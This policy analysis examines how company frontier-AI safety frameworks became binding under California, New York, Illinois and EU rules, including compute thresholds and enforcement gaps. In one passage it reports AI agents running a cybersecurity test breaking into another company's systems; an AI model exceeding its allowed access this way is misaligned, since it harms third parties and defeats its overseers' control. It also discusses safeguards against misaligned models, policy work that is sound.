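# Pre-release safety and security requirements for frontier AI models: turning company frameworks into binding standards

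## What company safety frameworks are and how laws came to rely on them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually define these models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and often add a test of the developer's revenue or spending. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it.

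The companies that build frontier models publish safety frameworks, which describe how they look for severe risks, test for them, limit them and keep the models secure. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. These documents typically deal with a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members write such frameworks. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in 2023. In 2025 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois attached legal duties to them.

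The laws differ in the harms they cover. American state laws use the term "catastrophic risk", meaning mass casualties or very large damage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the usual thresholds at 50 to 100 deaths for casualties and $1 billion for damage. The EU's term, "systemic risk", is broader and includes disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

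### Why the duties fall on developers, and often before release

Most of what a regulator would want to know about a new model is at first known only to the company training it. The 2025 paper *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* lists information a developer could share: the training run's expected dates and amount of computation, the contents of the training data (biological sequences, for instance), the computing cluster's location, the model's expected capabilities, and how the company will detect that the model is nearing a risk threshold. Outsiders can guess at the size of a data centre, but the developer has to supply the rest.

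Frontier companies also have more technical expertise than governments. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out California's law, starts from the premise that these companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge. Governments have narrowed the gap a little. CSIS notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five developers to examine models before release, but the agreements are voluntary. Because a developer that knows the most about a risk also has the most to gain from releasing the model, there is reason both to demand its evidence and to have someone else check it.

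Release means making a model available to people outside the developer. If the developer publishes the weights, copies spread that it cannot recall, and anyone who holds one can remove the safeguards. If it keeps the weights and sells access through its own servers, it can later withdraw the model or tighten the safeguards, but it cannot undo harm already done. Product regulators can often wait for accidents and learn from them, but that works badly when the first accident might be an epidemic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists harms that would be immediate or impossible to remedy as one criterion for tracking a capability closely.

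However, release is not always the right point at which to apply requirements. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The harm came from internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model in its own work. Model weights can also be stolen before release. A rule that applies only at release therefore misses some of the events that pre-release rules exist to prevent, and several companies have included duties for the development stage in their frameworks.

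### The parts of a framework

The most useful breakdown of these frameworks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and finds nine recurring elements. They work roughly as follows, in the order a developer would meet them.

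A company begins with threat models, which are plausible paths from a model's abilities to a disaster. The common ones are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The company then derives a capability threshold from each threat model, stating the level of dangerous ability that calls for specified safeguards. Nine of the twelve frameworks have such thresholds.

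Companies then use evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, to determine whether it has reached a threshold. METR counts nine companies that say when or how often they will test, but only seven that commit to drawing out the model's full ability. A test that fails to do so can make a dangerous model look safe.

All twelve companies then describe safeguards for deployment, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring for misuse or restricting access. Eleven describe security for the model weights. A company also needs a rule for stopping if the risk that remains after these measures, called residual risk, is too high. Nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Finally, all twelve name some form of accountability, such as a board committee or outside reviewers, and say how they will update the document.

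METR's tally records whether each element is present and gives little information about its quality. Every company's framework includes the parts that describe a process, but fewer include the parts that could force a decision. On METR's reading, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds, and Cohere's framework dealt largely with issues such as malware and discriminatory outputs. A company could therefore satisfy a law that requires only "a framework" with a document that sets no capability thresholds.

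Companies also revise their frameworks. Anthropic issued a rewritten third version in February 2026, saying it had learned the benefits and shortcomings of the original from two years of use. By July the framework had reached version 3.4, which has chapters on a safety roadmap, periodic risk reports and outside review, with notes on the "AI Safety Levels" in an appendix. Google DeepMind added a new class of "tracked" capability levels in April 2026. METR's counts describe the versions of late 2025 and may not hold for the current ones.

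### If-then commitments

A conditional rule connects the parts of a framework. If a model can do X, the company must have safeguards Y in place before it proceeds to step Z. Otherwise, it must stop. This appeals to both sides because nobody has to agree on when models will be able to do X. A developer sure that dangerous capabilities are decades away can sign the same commitment as one who expects them next spring, since it requires little until the condition is met.

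OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity follows this if-then logic. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maintainers do not yet know about) of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. It also reaches the threshold if, given a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish. In either case, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

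The next threshold down, High, is less strict. Development may continue under stronger security, but the company must have safeguards against misuse ready before external deployment, and safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions) ready before large-scale internal use.

In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the testing that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component. Astra far outperformed its predecessor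 on that test, during which it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it assembled working attack chains against both.

On 1 September OpenAI declared the threshold met for the first time. It released Astra two days later but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI partly halted development, and says it did so mainly because of the Hugging Face break-in. It paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the break-in, continued smaller work under stricter controls, and kept its larger training runs on hold for longer. On 28 August, four days before the public designation, it restarted the largest of these runs. This can be read as compliance, because the halt only had to last until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI says it put new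 safety and security requirements in place before the restart.

But the 2025 framework did not specify the Critical standard. OpenAI wrote it after the model was finished but before releasing it, then judged the result sufficient itself. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. An if-then commitment binds a developer roughly to the extent that the "then" is specified in advance.

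The wording may change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, although in September OpenAI still applied the threshold as worded in the 2025 version.

### How the documents gained legal weight

In 2023, OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models. No licensing regime followed, and companies wrote their own policies instead. Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its own policy in December.

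Governments first took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to be open about their approach to frontier safety and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. Four more companies joined later; the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records its last additions on 7 February 2025. METR could find twelve published frameworks at the end of 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had apparently published nothing that METR would count.

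California tried to make safety requirements binding the same year. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers, providers of computing power and auditors, and required a means of shutting a model down completely. Industry strongly opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He also commissioned a group of experts to advise on what a better-founded law might look like.

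The California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025 first outlined the "trust but verify" approach to frontier AI. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a way out of an evidence dilemma. A legislature that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, because the technology changes so fast, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Under this approach, the law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies powers to check their claims. This is partly meant to produce the evidence that a later, firmer law would need.

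The laws then came quickly. In Europe, where officials had scrambled in 2023 to fit generative models into the AI Act, the *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose models was finalized on 10 July 2025, giving developers a way to show that they meet the Act's duties. Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, that September. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, modeled on the California and New York laws. Governor JB Pritzker said the state needed its own law because Congress and the president were unwilling to pass one (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

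One explanation for why these laws rely on company documents is that regulators could not yet write the technical rules themselves. Politics may also explain it, since CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed and the modest ones, which mirrored what the industry already did, became law. The pattern comes from only half a dozen bills, and Illinois is a partial exception because it made independent audits compulsory, which California and New York had considered and dropped. Still, it suggests that the laws' starting point was partly what companies had already been willing to promise.

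That bargain is now in question. After a run of AI-driven cyberattacks, Newsom convened a second panel, and in November 2026 he took its 85-page plan to Washington. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the recommendations include state-set safety standards and a requirement that developers prove they can shut a model down. The shutdown requirement resembles one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047. These are proposals, and legislators could not introduce bills on them until 7 December.

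Little is binding at the federal level. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes the White House accord of September 2026 as a voluntary pledge joined by the heads of six companies. The lawyer Jonathan Tam writes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that the bills in Congress have not yet become law. The New York and Illinois regimes both start on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* gives the same date for Illinois.

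| Instrument | Whom it covers | Position in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Twenty signatory companies | Voluntary | METR |
| White House accord | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI, Nvidia | Voluntary | CBS News |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models; the Code covers those that sign it | Act is binding law; signing the Code is optional | CSIS |
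| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the framework duty on large ones | In force since January 2026 | The Paypers |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | In force from 1 January 2027; registration due by that date | The Paypers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | In force from 1 January 2027; annual audits from 2028 | Fox 32 Chicago, CBS News, Tam |
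| Bills in Congress | Nobody yet | Not law | Tam |

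## Ways to make a company's framework binding

A company that breaks a voluntary framework risks little more than embarrassment. Lawmakers can add legal consequences in three ways. They can require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, as California did, followed by New York and Illinois. They can set general duties in statute and leave the details to a code negotiated with the industry, as the EU did. Or they can adopt a technical standard or federal rule that someone else has written.

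A developer might say in its framework that it will "consider" having outsiders test its models, then release one that no outsider has tested. Whether that breaks the law depends largely on who wrote the rule the developer had to meet.

### Publishing a framework and following it

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The quotation is from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws. In the framework, the developer describes how it "approaches" ten topics. Four concern model assessment: thresholds for dangerous capability, the safeguards that follow from them, review of both before the developer deploys the model or uses it extensively in-house, and the use of third parties to check the work. The other six are technical standards, security for unreleased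 weights, incidents, risks from internal use, internal governance, and updates to the framework.

The legislature chose the framework's topics, and the developer writes the content. No official approves the framework, and none of the three states lets an official block a model's release because its framework is weak.

The day before release, the developer must have its framework online, but it need not have published anything about the new model. The transparency report that SB 53 requires for each new model may appear "before, or concurrently with" deployment. That report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must therefore have done the assessments by release, but outsiders might not see the summaries until the day the model comes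 out.

A large developer can incur a penalty under SB 53 for failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, failing to report a critical safety incident, or failing to follow its framework. The law sets no penalty for releasing a dangerous model, so if the framework allowed the release and the developer described the risk honestly, the state would have to look for a claim under some other law.

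The developer can also change the framework's content at any time without anyone's consent. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The act does not settle which version binds the developer during those 30 days, so the developer might drop a commitment shortly before a release that would have broken it and publish its justification afterwards.

New York ended up with nearly the same text as California. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). To address this, she signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned the act with California's, which leaves most of the specifics to the companies. MultiState's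 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final law also omits the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

The remaining differences in wording may matter. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer "describes in detail how" it "handles" the ten topics. A company can have an approach to something it never does, but it is harder to describe in detail how it handles it. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it adopt rules to implement the law, including further reporting or publication requirements. New York can therefore demand fuller frameworks without new legislation, though it is less clear that the office could dictate what a company promises in them.

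New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until they file a disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. It need not include anything about the model's safety, so the requirement is not a safety licence, though it resembles one.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using "the same core regulatory template". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes the verb "approaches" from California's law and the disclosure statement from New York's, and adds a yearly independent audit.

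In Illinois, a large developer must file its disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, but the duty to write and follow a framework begins only on 1 January 2028, as does the audit requirement. The section on transparency reports has no such delay, so during 2027 Illinois will apparently require summaries of assessments made under a framework that it does not yet require. This gap may do little harm, since California already requires a framework from the same companies.

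### A general duty filled in by a negotiated code

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk four duties that apply whatever the developers have promised, and it does not mention frameworks. They must evaluate the model using standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

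The duties are also too general to follow unaided. Competent engineers could disagree about which tests reflect the state of the art, for example. The Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it with input from developers and other interested groups, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain that a signatory still writes its own framework, but must meet the risk-management criteria in the Code and supply the framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The signatory also gives the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time it puts the model on the market.

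The EU AI Act's *Article 56* called for codes of practice by 2 May 2025. If no code could be finalized by 2 August, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules instead. The drafters missed the May date and finished on 10 July. Developers in the talks knew that if the talks failed, they might face rules they had not helped to write. A company drafting its own framework under SB 53 does not face that pressure.

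Signing the Code is optional, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* describes it as not legally binding. The EU AI Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117*, calls codes "a central tool" for compliance. Latham & Watkins also says that official endorsement gave the Code "general validity". Under the Act, however, the Commission grants general validity through an implementing act, which is separate from the published assessment of whether a code is adequate.

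A developer that does not sign the Code has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether they suffice. Signatories and non-signatories both commit a breach by failing the duties in Article 55. Following the Code is a way to prove that a developer has met those duties, and a signatory that departs from it loses that ready-made proof. In California, by contrast, the attorney general has to show that the company broke the act or its own framework.

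The Code changes more slowly than a company's own framework. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, may facilitate formal updates as technology and risks change, and can issue guidance in the meantime. A developer may revise its framework more often, but it cannot loosen the Code's criteria by itself.

### Adopting an outside standard

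European lawmakers meant the Code to be temporary. Article 55 lets developers rely on a code only until there is a harmonized standard, which is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request. Regulators then presume that a developer that follows the standard has met the legal duties the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

Under the Illinois act, the state's emergency management agency is to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that are substantially equivalent to the state's own rules on incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits. A developer that declares it will follow a designated text counts as complying with the whole act to the extent that it follows that text, and violates the act if it fails to meet it. California and New York have similar clauses, but only for incident reports. Little at the federal level is binding yet, so the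 Illinois agency may find nothing to designate.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would in effect bring a European code into state law. It would treat a developer as having met one of the bill's central duties if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, or if it made a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

With an outside standard, a standards body or a federal agency writes the requirements. Before release, the developer must have whatever the standard calls for, which might be test results or a certificate. If the standard is specific, an inspector can detect departures from it more easily than departures from a company's own framework. All developers must also meet the same standard, so their results can be compared.

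Relying on outside texts means giving up some control over timing. A state agency can stop recognizing a federal text that is no longer adequate, but it cannot rewrite the text, and standards bodies work at their own pace. Drafters must also ensure that penalties apply to violations of the outside text. The Illinois act makes failure to comply with a designated federal text a violation, but omits it from the section listing which failures carry a civil penalty.

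A standard also doesn't have to be specific. One that only required companies to have a process for deciding about outside testing would leave them as free as before. SB 53 already refers to standards, but only loosely, since it requires a developer to describe how it approaches incorporating them.

### A promise to "consider" outside testing

California's attorney general could argue that a developer has a deficient framework if it promised to consider outside tests and ran none. SB 53 requires the developer to describe its approach to "using third parties", and a company that uses none arguably has no approach to describe. But the act doesn't require developers to use third parties, and deciding case by case is an approach of a sort.

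The better argument is about conduct, since a company that promised to consider outside testing has to actually consider it. The company broke its framework if nobody raised the matter before release, but probably kept it if two managers discussed it for ten minutes and said no. The evidence would be in the company's emails and calendars, and an employee might have to disclose it. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general.

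California does at least require the developer to state in its transparency report how far third-party evaluators took part. In this case, the developer would have to disclose that none did, but would not have to explain why.

New York's wording makes a bare promise harder to defend. A company that describes "in detail" how it handles outside testing would presumably have to say who decides, when, and on what grounds, and the attorney general could check each of these details. Even so, a company could describe a careful procedure and still decide against outside testing every time.

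From 2028, an auditor in Illinois would look for evidence that the company had considered the question. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report material deviations from the act's requirements, including the requirement that the company follow its framework. But the audit checks compliance and does not test the model, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance even if nobody outside the company had ever examined what the model can do.

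The word "consider" would not help the developer under the EU Code, because the duty comes from the Code rather than the company's own wording. A signatory normally has to bring in qualified independent evaluators. It may do without them if the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it has to treat the missing check as added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The developer would have to show that one of these exceptions applied. If it had not signed, it could argue that its in-house tests met the state of the art, since Article 55 does not specify who must do the testing. The Commission would decide whether to accept that argument.

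The developer would clearly be in breach if the standard required outside testing. If the standard left that choice to the developer, the inquiry would again depend on those emails and calendars.

### Whether the duty rewards vague promises

The main objection to the state laws is that they expose a company to more legal risk when it promises more. A developer that promises two months of outside testing before every release risks a penalty if it stops at six weeks, while a competitor that promises only to consider testing risks very little by doing none. The more careful company's lawyers will probably advise it to promise less next time.

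The laws contain some protection against this. A developer must cover all ten topics and cannot claim to do things it does not do. But in California, neither rule sets a minimum for what a developer must promise.

Researchers can measure, at least roughly, how vague the promises are. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and sorted them into four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. For each company on each criterion, they recorded a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning, and a suggested improvement. They then weighted the criteria and turned the scores into percentages.

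Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

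Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for risks nobody has yet identified, because their frameworks keep to familiar categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks have capability thresholds, but outsiders can check little when a threshold relies on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Companies mostly described open research directions for preventing loss of control of a model. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

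The sentence about "considering" outside tests is also typical. Most of the twelve used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, so all of them could lower their standards together without any one company breaking its commitments. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may serve better as tools for a company's own learning than as a way for outsiders to hold it accountable.

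The researchers graded documents, so an 18% score does not mean that a company manages 18% of its risks. A company may do much more or much less than it writes down. The researchers assessed whether a commitment was present, which is easier to establish than whether it was any good, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. Their criteria follow a risk-management framework published earlier in 2025 by Siméon Campos and others. Campos also co-wrote the assessment, so the companies were marked against an ideal he had helped to write. Someone who doubted that nuclear power is a good model for AI could reasonably weight the criteria differently and get a different ranking.

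For the legal question, though, grading a framework's text is less of a weakness than it seems, because California enforces what the company wrote. If the company wrote "may consider", its good conduct internally does not make the promise more enforceable.

The study cannot show that the law causes vagueness, because the frameworks were already vague when companies published them, before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Testing the objection would require comparing versions written before and after that date to see whether firm commitments had become softer. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened commitments in earlier revisions without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires companies to publish a justification for every material change, which should make the comparison easier.

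### Disclosure first or rules first

Defenders of the California approach accept that it leaves a lot to the companies, but think this is right for now. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues cite the evidence dilemma and argue that disclosure now should inform firmer rules later. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

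The scores in the table partly support this argument. In risk analysis, even the best practices of all twelve companies combined score only 39%, so a legislature that prescribed a method would have little working practice to copy and could easily pick the wrong one. In governance, however, the combined best practices score 75%, and other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors. A legislature already seems to have enough evidence to require a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars to name the person who can stop a release.

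Whether disclosure produces evidence also depends on what companies disclose. A regulator learns very little about which practices work from a framework full of "as appropriate". Much of the other information stays out of public view, because developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, and incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first annual, anonymized summary of incidents is not due until 1 January 2027. At the end of 2026, the claim that SB 53 will inform better rules is still mostly a prediction.

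Singer, Ziosi and colleagues concede much of this. They leave California to decide during implementation how detailed frameworks should be. They also say that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that government gets enough information about serious incidents, and that SB 53 should not be the final step. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since moved to Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, has moved to OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. The people who explain, obey and administer the law come from a small circle, though this does not refute their argument.

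Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has criticized SB 53 for lacking verification. The law does provide some means of verification. It forbids false statements, protects whistleblowers, requires developers to keep unredacted documents for five years, and lets the attorney general sue. But it does not require an audit or an outside test, and it gives no agency a new power to inspect a developer's work. The text of the statute therefore largely supports the criticism. Illinois has partly addressed it.

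A legislature could close some of the gap without choosing a testing method. California already requires large developers to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If the law also required a developer that used none to explain why and to state who made that decision, the developer in the example would have to put a reason on record. The existing ban on false statements would cover that reason, and the attorney general could compare it with the company's files.

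## Which models are covered and when the duty begins

Whether a law applies to a model, and from what date, usually depends first on the number of operations used in training. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. CSIS traces the American figure to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded.

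The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training computation as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Lawmakers still have a practical reason to use it, because a developer plans and pays for its computing power in advance and can estimate the total before there is a model to test.

### Working out the total

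Engineers commonly estimate the computation for a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word), like this:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than three times the EU threshold but about a third of the state threshold.

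Developers then usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. All three state laws count the computation used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. The EU Act counts "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training". The European Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle, and tells companies below the threshold to keep monitoring their total in case they cross it.

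Suppose the developer in the example runs reinforcement learning over 25 trillion tokens. Training on those tokens adds 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The model also has to generate them first, which takes about two operations per parameter per token and adds another 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above the EU line? | Above the state line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training only | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
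| Plus training on the reinforcement-learning tokens | 9.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Plus generating those tokens | 1.16 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The developer's status under state law depends on whether the generating step counts. It probably does, since this kind of reinforcement learning requires it, but none of the three statutes settles the question. A company near the threshold has an incentive to read the definition as excluding that step.

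A model's advertised size can be a misleading guide to its training compute. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with two trillion parameters that uses 100 billion for each token would need about 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds.

### What the tests catch and miss

A computation threshold misses models that became capable with less computation, through better data or methods. Governor Newsom made this objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, warning that "smaller, specialized models" might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

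The laws also exclude specialized models. The state laws cover only models "designed for generality of output", and the EU rules cover only general-purpose models. The European Commission says, for example, that a model trained only to transcribe speech is outside the rules however much computation its training used. By the same reasoning, a model built solely to design proteins would probably fall outside all four laws, even if it could help someone make a toxin.

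Under the state laws, a covered developer's duties depend on its revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, also gives smaller frontier developers some duties, although CSIS describes it as covering only large ones. Smaller developers must publish the basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but they do not need a framework. In New York and Illinois, the civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers, so smaller ones risk little by ignoring them.

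Because the revenue test counts affiliates, the fuller duties apply even to a small laboratory if its parent company is rich. But a start-up that has raised billions and sells nothing could train a model of any size without being required to have a framework. The test is meant to spare companies compliance costs they cannot afford, and spending on computing would be a better measure for that purpose than sales. Michigan's HB 4668, a bill still at an early stage, uses computing spending. CSIS reports that it would cover developers that spent over $5 million on computation for a model and over $100 million on all their models in the past year.

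New York also exempts the state's accredited universities when they are doing academic AI research, according to the New York State Senate's text.

The European Commission may designate a model below the EU's threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and the duties begin when the Commission informs the developer. After six months, the developer may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

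Designation can cover a cheap but capable model that a threshold misses. However, someone has to notice the model first, and officials may not learn what it can do until it is on the market. Designation also gives officials more discretion, which makes it harder for a small company to know in advance whether it will have duties.

In the EU, crossing the threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest. The owner of the 400-billion-parameter model could argue that it is well behind the frontier, because the legal test compares it with the most advanced models of the day, and that standard rises. The developer has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. It cannot escape those duties by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of meeting them.

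American lawmakers have mostly avoided this kind of discretion. CSIS notes that an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but would not have let him extend the law to them. The final act only requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The federal government allows more discretion in its voluntary programme. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, a legal news site, a recent executive order sets no computation threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose which models to cover.

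### How many models, and how a regulator would know

Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. That makes about eighteen above the EU line. The note on Mondaq, written after Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July, also puts only "a handful" above 10^26. It cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, without naming the analysts who made it.

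The count of three is almost certainly too low. All three models came out in 2025, and at least one company has very likely trained a model as large since. Developers of closed models released in 2026 seldom disclose how much computation they used, so a model can be missing from the list because nobody outside the company could estimate it. CSIS infers from the list that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, which assumes that a model without an estimate is small.

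A regulator without the developer's records could estimate training compute from the hardware. Suppose a company ran 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of their maximum for 100 days. The total would be about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the run actually lasted 150 days, the total would be about 1.04 × 10^26, and a regulator who assumed 100 days would wrongly place the model below the state threshold. The method works well only for models far above or below a threshold.

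The EU avoids much of this guesswork by requiring developers to report. A developer whose model meets or will meet the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must give its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it reached that figure. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the developer.

None of the three state laws requires a developer to report how much computation it uses. California has no register of frontier developers. New York and Illinois require the disclosure statement described earlier, which identifies the company and its owners. Under both statutes, the statement must include all the information the responsible agency requires, so the agencies could perhaps add a question about computation without new legislation. That would help them check the companies that file, but a company that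 wrongly believed it was below the threshold would still not file.

### Before training

The EU duty to notify can begin before training starts. Companies know how much computation they have set aside, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run. A company planning the 400-billion-parameter model would know from its plan that the model would exceed the computation threshold. It would have to notify the Commission but would not have to wait for permission.

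Under the Commission's guidelines, the EU's risk-assessment duties also start early, because the Commission counts a model's life from the start of the main training run. This reading is in some tension with the Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development "before they are placed on the market". A company that trained a very large model and never marketed it could argue that the duties never applied. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

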